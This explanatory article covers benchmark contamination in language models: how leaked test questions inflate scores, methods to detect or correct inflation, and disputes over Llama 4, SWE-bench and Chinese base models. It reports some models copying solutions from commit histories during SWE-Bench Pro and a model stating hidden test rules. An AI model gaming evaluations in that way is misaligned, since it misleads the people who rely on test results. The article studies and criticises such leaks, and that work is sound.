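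### One replica and the "irreducible" loss

The most striking claim in the study concerns the models' loss on the test set. The team fitted a scaling law for each number of replicas R:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as C grows. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain however much computing power was used. The fitted value of E fell from 3.594 with no replicas to 0.0347 with 316. At a loss of 3.594, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 2.7 percent; at 0.0347, it gives 97 percent.

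With one copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, the floor that the fitted curve predicts for clean data however much computing power is used. Schaeffer had joked that phi-CTNL improved faster than a power law. The real models still follow a power law, but contamination makes it steeper and lowers its floor almost to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the comparison with infinite computing power assumes the curve continues indefinitely. That is a strong assumption to base on so little data. Each curve has three adjustable numbers but at most five points, because the team trained only one model at each of five sizes for each replica count. The models cover only a hundredfold range of computing power. A typical probability of 2.7 percent is also a poor prediction, and it is hard to believe that a huge model trained on clean web text could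 never beat it.

A lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model memorised anything. Ordinary web text contains little competition mathematics, so even one copy of the MATH test set would teach a model the layout, notation and style of its solutions. A copy of MATH's official training set would have been a useful comparison, because it has the same style but different problems. The single copy of the test set lowered the loss but did not improve the scores, which stayed near baseline until there were many more copies.

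### What happens after the leak

Further training can hide a leak or undo its effect. When the team trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the extra web text lowered the test loss of clean models and raised that of heavily contaminated ones. The switch from lowering to raising the loss came at 32 copies of the test set for the 34M-parameter model and at one copy for the 93M-parameter model. These models forgot the test even though they were trained without weight decay.

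Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set similarly helped models that had seen fewer than 10 replicas of the test set and hurt those that had seen more. The contaminated models still learned some mathematics, since fine-tuning usually improved their predictions on problems with changed numbers. But they also forgot memorised solutions, and for models this small the loss outweighed the gain. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning might therefore mean that the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

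Scores also depended heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but it cut the scores of models with 1,000 replicas by a factor of up to 40. The drop was larger for longer solutions: in the largest model with 316 replicas, accuracy fell by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens.

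This happens because a model reciting from memory has to get every token right. If its loss levels off at E per token, the chance of reciting T tokens correctly is about e^(−ET). With E at 0.01, that is 37 percent for 100 tokens and 2 percent for 400. If the loss instead keeps falling towards zero as the solution goes on, the model can recite for longer. If it falls faster than 1/t, where t is the token's position, the losses add up to a finite total, so the model has a reasonable chance of finishing a solution of any length. Higher temperatures slow the fall and can slow it enough that the total is no longer finite.

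Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" and suggest it as a test for contamination that needs no access to the training data. The test would need careful calibration, since high temperatures also make clean models perform worse. They also acknowledge that the study used only one benchmark, one model design and one kind of web text. The largest model was tiny by current standards, and in a model that can actually do mathematics, memory and reasoning might combine in ways these experiments couldn't show.

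### Soft contamination

A model that has memorised exact questions does worse when someone rewords them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures leaks by the gap between a model's scores on the original and reworded questions. After correction for the difficulty of the rewordings, fine-tuning on test questions produced a gap of 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fine-tuning on the official training questions produced none. This method would miss training that raises both scores equally, as practice on very similar questions might.

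In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for what they call soft contamination, which is text that means the same as a test item but is worded differently. They computed embeddings for 1 percent of the pretraining data and all the fine-tuning data, found the closest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge which were real duplicates.

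They found such duplicates for 78 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Olmo 3's data also contained exact copies of at least half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported scores. A later version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), added human checks and a stricter second pass, and the CodeForces figure fell to 76 percent.

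These figures don't imply that anyone copied the tests. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without knowing of MBPP. The ZebraLogic copies are more troubling. They were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, so no later training on new text could make the model forget them. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could search its data only because its developers had published it.

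Next they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, using either exact copies or altered versions with the same meaning, and tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its altered versions are the most heavily altered stories for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Altered versions, seen half | Altered versions, unseen half |
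|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on mysteries it had never seen. An algorithm generated MuSR's stories from trees of clues, so all the mysteries have a similar structure, and a model trained on half of them also gets better at the rest. This is training on the test task, whether or not the developer intends it. Holding back some of the questions would not reveal it, because the score on those rises too.

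Spiesberger and colleagues call this learning shallow because the model did not improve on a different benchmark of detective stories. That description fits the MBPP results less well, since Olmo 3 rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent on HumanEval after training on altered MBPP problems, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Olmo 3 also learned from solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the gains may come from imitating that model.

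The team then tested a more realistic amount of leaked data by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were altered versions of half the MuSR mysteries. It scored 66.4 percent on that half and 54.4 percent on the other, compared with 50.0 percent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Qwen3 did not improve on the unseen half, though in the later version the team reports gains of 10 to 11 points on unseen items for both models and for Qwen3.5. Even this share of leaked data is high, because the team based it on how often duplicates of MBPP problems appear in Olmo 3's data, and MBPP's simple exercises are among the most common test questions. They had found no duplicates of MuSR mysteries in the data.

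## 2024 to 2026: leaderboards, disputed scores and attempts at repair

In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of models with public weights. A model could climb it without being better than its rivals if test questions had leaked into its training data, if its developer had trained it on the test task, or if the developer had tried many versions and published only the best result. Only the first is contamination, but a reader of the leaderboard couldn't tell from a high score which had happened.

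### Measuring the effect instead of the leak

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) looked for inflated scores without examining training data. They redefined contamination as benchmark performance that does not carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. "Inflation" is a better word for this, because the definition can include models that never trained on the test questions and excludes leaks that no longer affect a model's score.

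Their method compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference set, which may consist of reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. One set may be harder than the other, so 20 comparison models take both. If a model's reference score puts it at the 70th percentile of the comparison models, it should also be at about the 70th percentile on the original. The inflation δ is the difference between the actual and expected scores:

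δ = S − F⁻¹(F_ref(S_ref))

S and S_ref are the model's scores on the original and reference sets, and F and F_ref convert scores on those sets into percentiles. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the reference set, which corresponds to 37 percent on the harder original. It scores 72 percent on the original, so its inflation is 35 points.

To test ConStat, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 and phi-2 models on benchmark questions. ConStat detected 98 percent of the models whose gains should not have carried over to new questions, while the best rival method detected 71 percent. Among existing models, it found highly inflated scores for Mistral-7B, Llama 3 70B, Yi-34B and the three models then at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

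ConStat's comparison models included phi-2, Phi-3 and several Mistral and Llama models. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that inflated scores among these models make the test more cautious. This protects innocent developers, but a clean result shows only that a model's scores are no more inflated than those of its peers. ConStat would find nothing if the scores of all the models were equally inflated.

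### Giving every model the same practice

By then many developers were doing the same thing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that technical reports from late 2023 onward began to describe pretraining data that included instructions or questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly based on how it affected benchmark scores.

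The researchers studied 56 base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but have not been tuned to follow instructions. They fitted accuracy A to the computing power C used in pretraining:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point where models begin to beat it, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same computing power.

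They then trained every model on the same set of practice questions before testing it. The set for MMLU had about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the set for GSM8K had about 600,000 mathematics problems. To check the method, they trained some of the older models on these questions first, then trained every model on them and looked at whether this removed the advantage.

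| Difference in accuracy, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared. Some model families that had looked much better no longer did, and recent families had improved only modestly on what older ones achieved with the same computing power.

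Leaked questions probably don't explain the original lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but they had a large advantage when the prompt listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. Models that had memorised the questions should have led in both formats.

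After training on the 600,000 practice problems, models with more pretraining still scored higher, and computing power predicted the scores better than before. This weakens the objection that so much practice might hide real differences between models. However, the method requires fine-tuning every model, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose developer keeps the weights private. It is also more useful to researchers studying where progress comes from than to someone choosing a model to use as it is, who may reasonably prefer one already trained on such problems.

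### Llama 4 and the best of many versions

Selective reporting can make a model look better even on a leaderboard with no fixed questions to leak. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating that put the Maverick model near the top. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating, and the released version ranked far lower. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test sets.

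Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by researchers at Cohere and several other institutions, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the release. Developers could withhold the results they disliked. The operators replied that private testing was open to every developer, and that the system was not unfair to the others because one company chose to submit more models. Cohere builds models that compete on the Arena, so it too had an interest in the dispute.

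Testing many versions inflates the best score even if the versions are equally good. If random error in each rating has a standard deviation of s, the highest of 27 ratings will on average be about 2s too high. New votes after release would correct that error. Choosing the version that best suits the Arena's voters is closer to training on the test task, and new votes would not correct for it.

### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

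Programming benchmarks had moved from short functions to repairs of real software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on it regularly when announcing new models.

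On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the problems were faulty, which is a separate issue from contamination. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for repairs to bugs that the report didn't describe.

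The second reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they should not have known. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, gave details of its description and fix, including line numbers. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence because the prompt contained a hint that nearly dictated the fix. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model recalled or how much this raised its score.

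Faulty tests favor models that remember details from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could fix the bug correctly and still fail the tests.

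OpenAI's figures also imply a rough ceiling of 83.6 percent, the score of a model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model passed more than 50 of the faulty problems. It may have memorized the fixes, but it may also have guessed the required names from the conventions of the surrounding code, which is a useful programming skill.

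Anthropic argued in the model's system card, a technical report published with it, that contamination did not explain the improvement. A Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, allowing for similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any of the compared models, and repeated the comparison with stricter and looser thresholds. This is a sensible way to compare models, and better evidence than a raw score. But a check for copied code and comments could miss a model that has memorized the bug's location and writes a differently worded fix.

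OpenAI advised putting passwords on published benchmarks and filtering training data strictly for canaries. Neither precaution would have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data, because the fixes were in public code repositories, in files without canaries, before anyone made a benchmark from them.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

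The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks faulty, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 faulty. Many had overly strict tests or unclear instructions, which lower scores, but some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass.

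According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Those models found the answers during the test, so cleaner training data would not have prevented this.

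In February OpenAI had also called for more privately written benchmarks, which keep questions off the web. But privacy makes faulty questions harder to find, as the two audits show. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tasks, and a private benchmark with the same share of broken tasks might be used to rank models for years without anyone noticing. Replacing the questions regularly gives each set less time to leak, but scores from different years are comparable only if the sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues needed several rounds of checks to match the difficulty of two sets of grade-school arithmetic questions.

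### Leaking questions on purpose

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert a few randomly chosen test questions into the training data a known number of times and keep others out. After training, developers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two groups. They use the difference to convert the model's probabilities for any other question into an estimate of whether it leaked.

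The correction needs two estimates for each question i: the probability pᵢ that it leaked, and the probability qᵢ that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. The second comes from how confidently another language model answers the same question. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for n questions is:

(1/n) · Σ [pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]

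Suppose a model correctly answers a question that has a 90 percent chance of having leaked, and that without a leak the model would have had a 40 percent chance (qᵢ) of getting it right. The answer then earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a point. A simpler correction ignores qᵢ and gives less weight to questions that probably leaked.

The team tried both corrections on two 8B-parameter models trained the same way, except that one had also seen test questions between 1 and 256 times. They used the clean model's score as the true score. In each simulated test, 30 percent of the 500 questions had leaked. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points.

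| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight on likely leaks | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, seen 64 or 256 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works well when the leaked questions are a random sample. When they are unusually easy, the correction turns a negligible error into a large one, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. When they are unusually hard, discounting them leaves an easier test. A developer with a real leak may not know which case applies. Questions seen only once are almost impossible to detect, but they also have little effect on the score.

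With spiking, ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the simpler correction, and they didn't have to come from the benchmark. Using Wikipedia passages instead cut the MMLU error for heavily repeated questions from 13.1 to 5.5 points, though it slightly increased the error for questions seen 16 times.

Wei and colleagues studied only exact copies, so their results provide little evidence about the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger's team found in Olmo 3's data. Spiking also depends on the developer, who must insert the questions before training and then publish a lower score than competitors who did nothing. Releasing the list of inserted questions would at least let outside auditors do the calculation themselves.

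### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports much more direct evidence of leaks. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after answering. Base models often generate new questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the test set, sometimes in their original order. The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with any answer options and the reference answer.

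The study tested four Chinese models on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, 85 percent of OpenBookQA and 80 percent of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74 percent of HumanEval but little else. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced less than 10 percent of HumanEval. The study includes no response from Baidu.

A model that produces a whole series of test questions word for word has very likely trained on them. WinoGrande is an exception because its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can write the other. All four models appeared to reproduce 13 to 14 percent of that benchmark, but the researchers say this is not evidence of a leak.

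The effect on scores is less clear. The team calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, which moved it from first to last among the four. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Tencent's model 1.3. About a third of DeepSeek's loss comes from WinoGrande, which the team left in the average.

These drops do not measure inflation, because the Anti-Hack score is calculated as if the model could not have answered any of the leaked questions by itself. In the formula from Wei's team, this means setting pᵢ to 1 and qᵢ to 0 for every leaked question. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it reproduced and its accuracy on the rest.

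| Benchmark | Share reproduced | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have made almost no difference, although the Anti-Hack score is 84 points lower. On GPQA, however, the leak may account for Baidu's entire lead, because ERNIE's 50 percent on the remaining questions is about what the other three models scored on the whole benchmark. This comparison could understate the inflation, because ERNIE may have trained on questions it didn't recite, or overstate it if the recited questions were easier. New questions of the same kind, like those in GSM1k, would give a better estimate.

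The researchers also repeated a test by Joachim Schaeffer (not Rylan) and Tilman Räuker on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The test checks whether a model states rules that a benchmark's hidden tests enforce but its instructions omit. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this while working on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Its predecessor did so in one. In a separate check, the team asked the model to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, and it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests used. That example is not conclusive, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, but guessing from textbooks would not explain why the newer model stated hidden rules in so many more tasks than its predecessor.

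The team wants developers to routinely report publicly how much test data they found in their training data and how they removed it. These reports would help most with verbatim leaks like ERNIE's, which a simple text search can find. They would help less with reworded questions, and outsiders can't check them unless the training data is public. But publishing the data exposes a developer to scrutiny that more secretive rivals avoid, as happened with Olmo 3.
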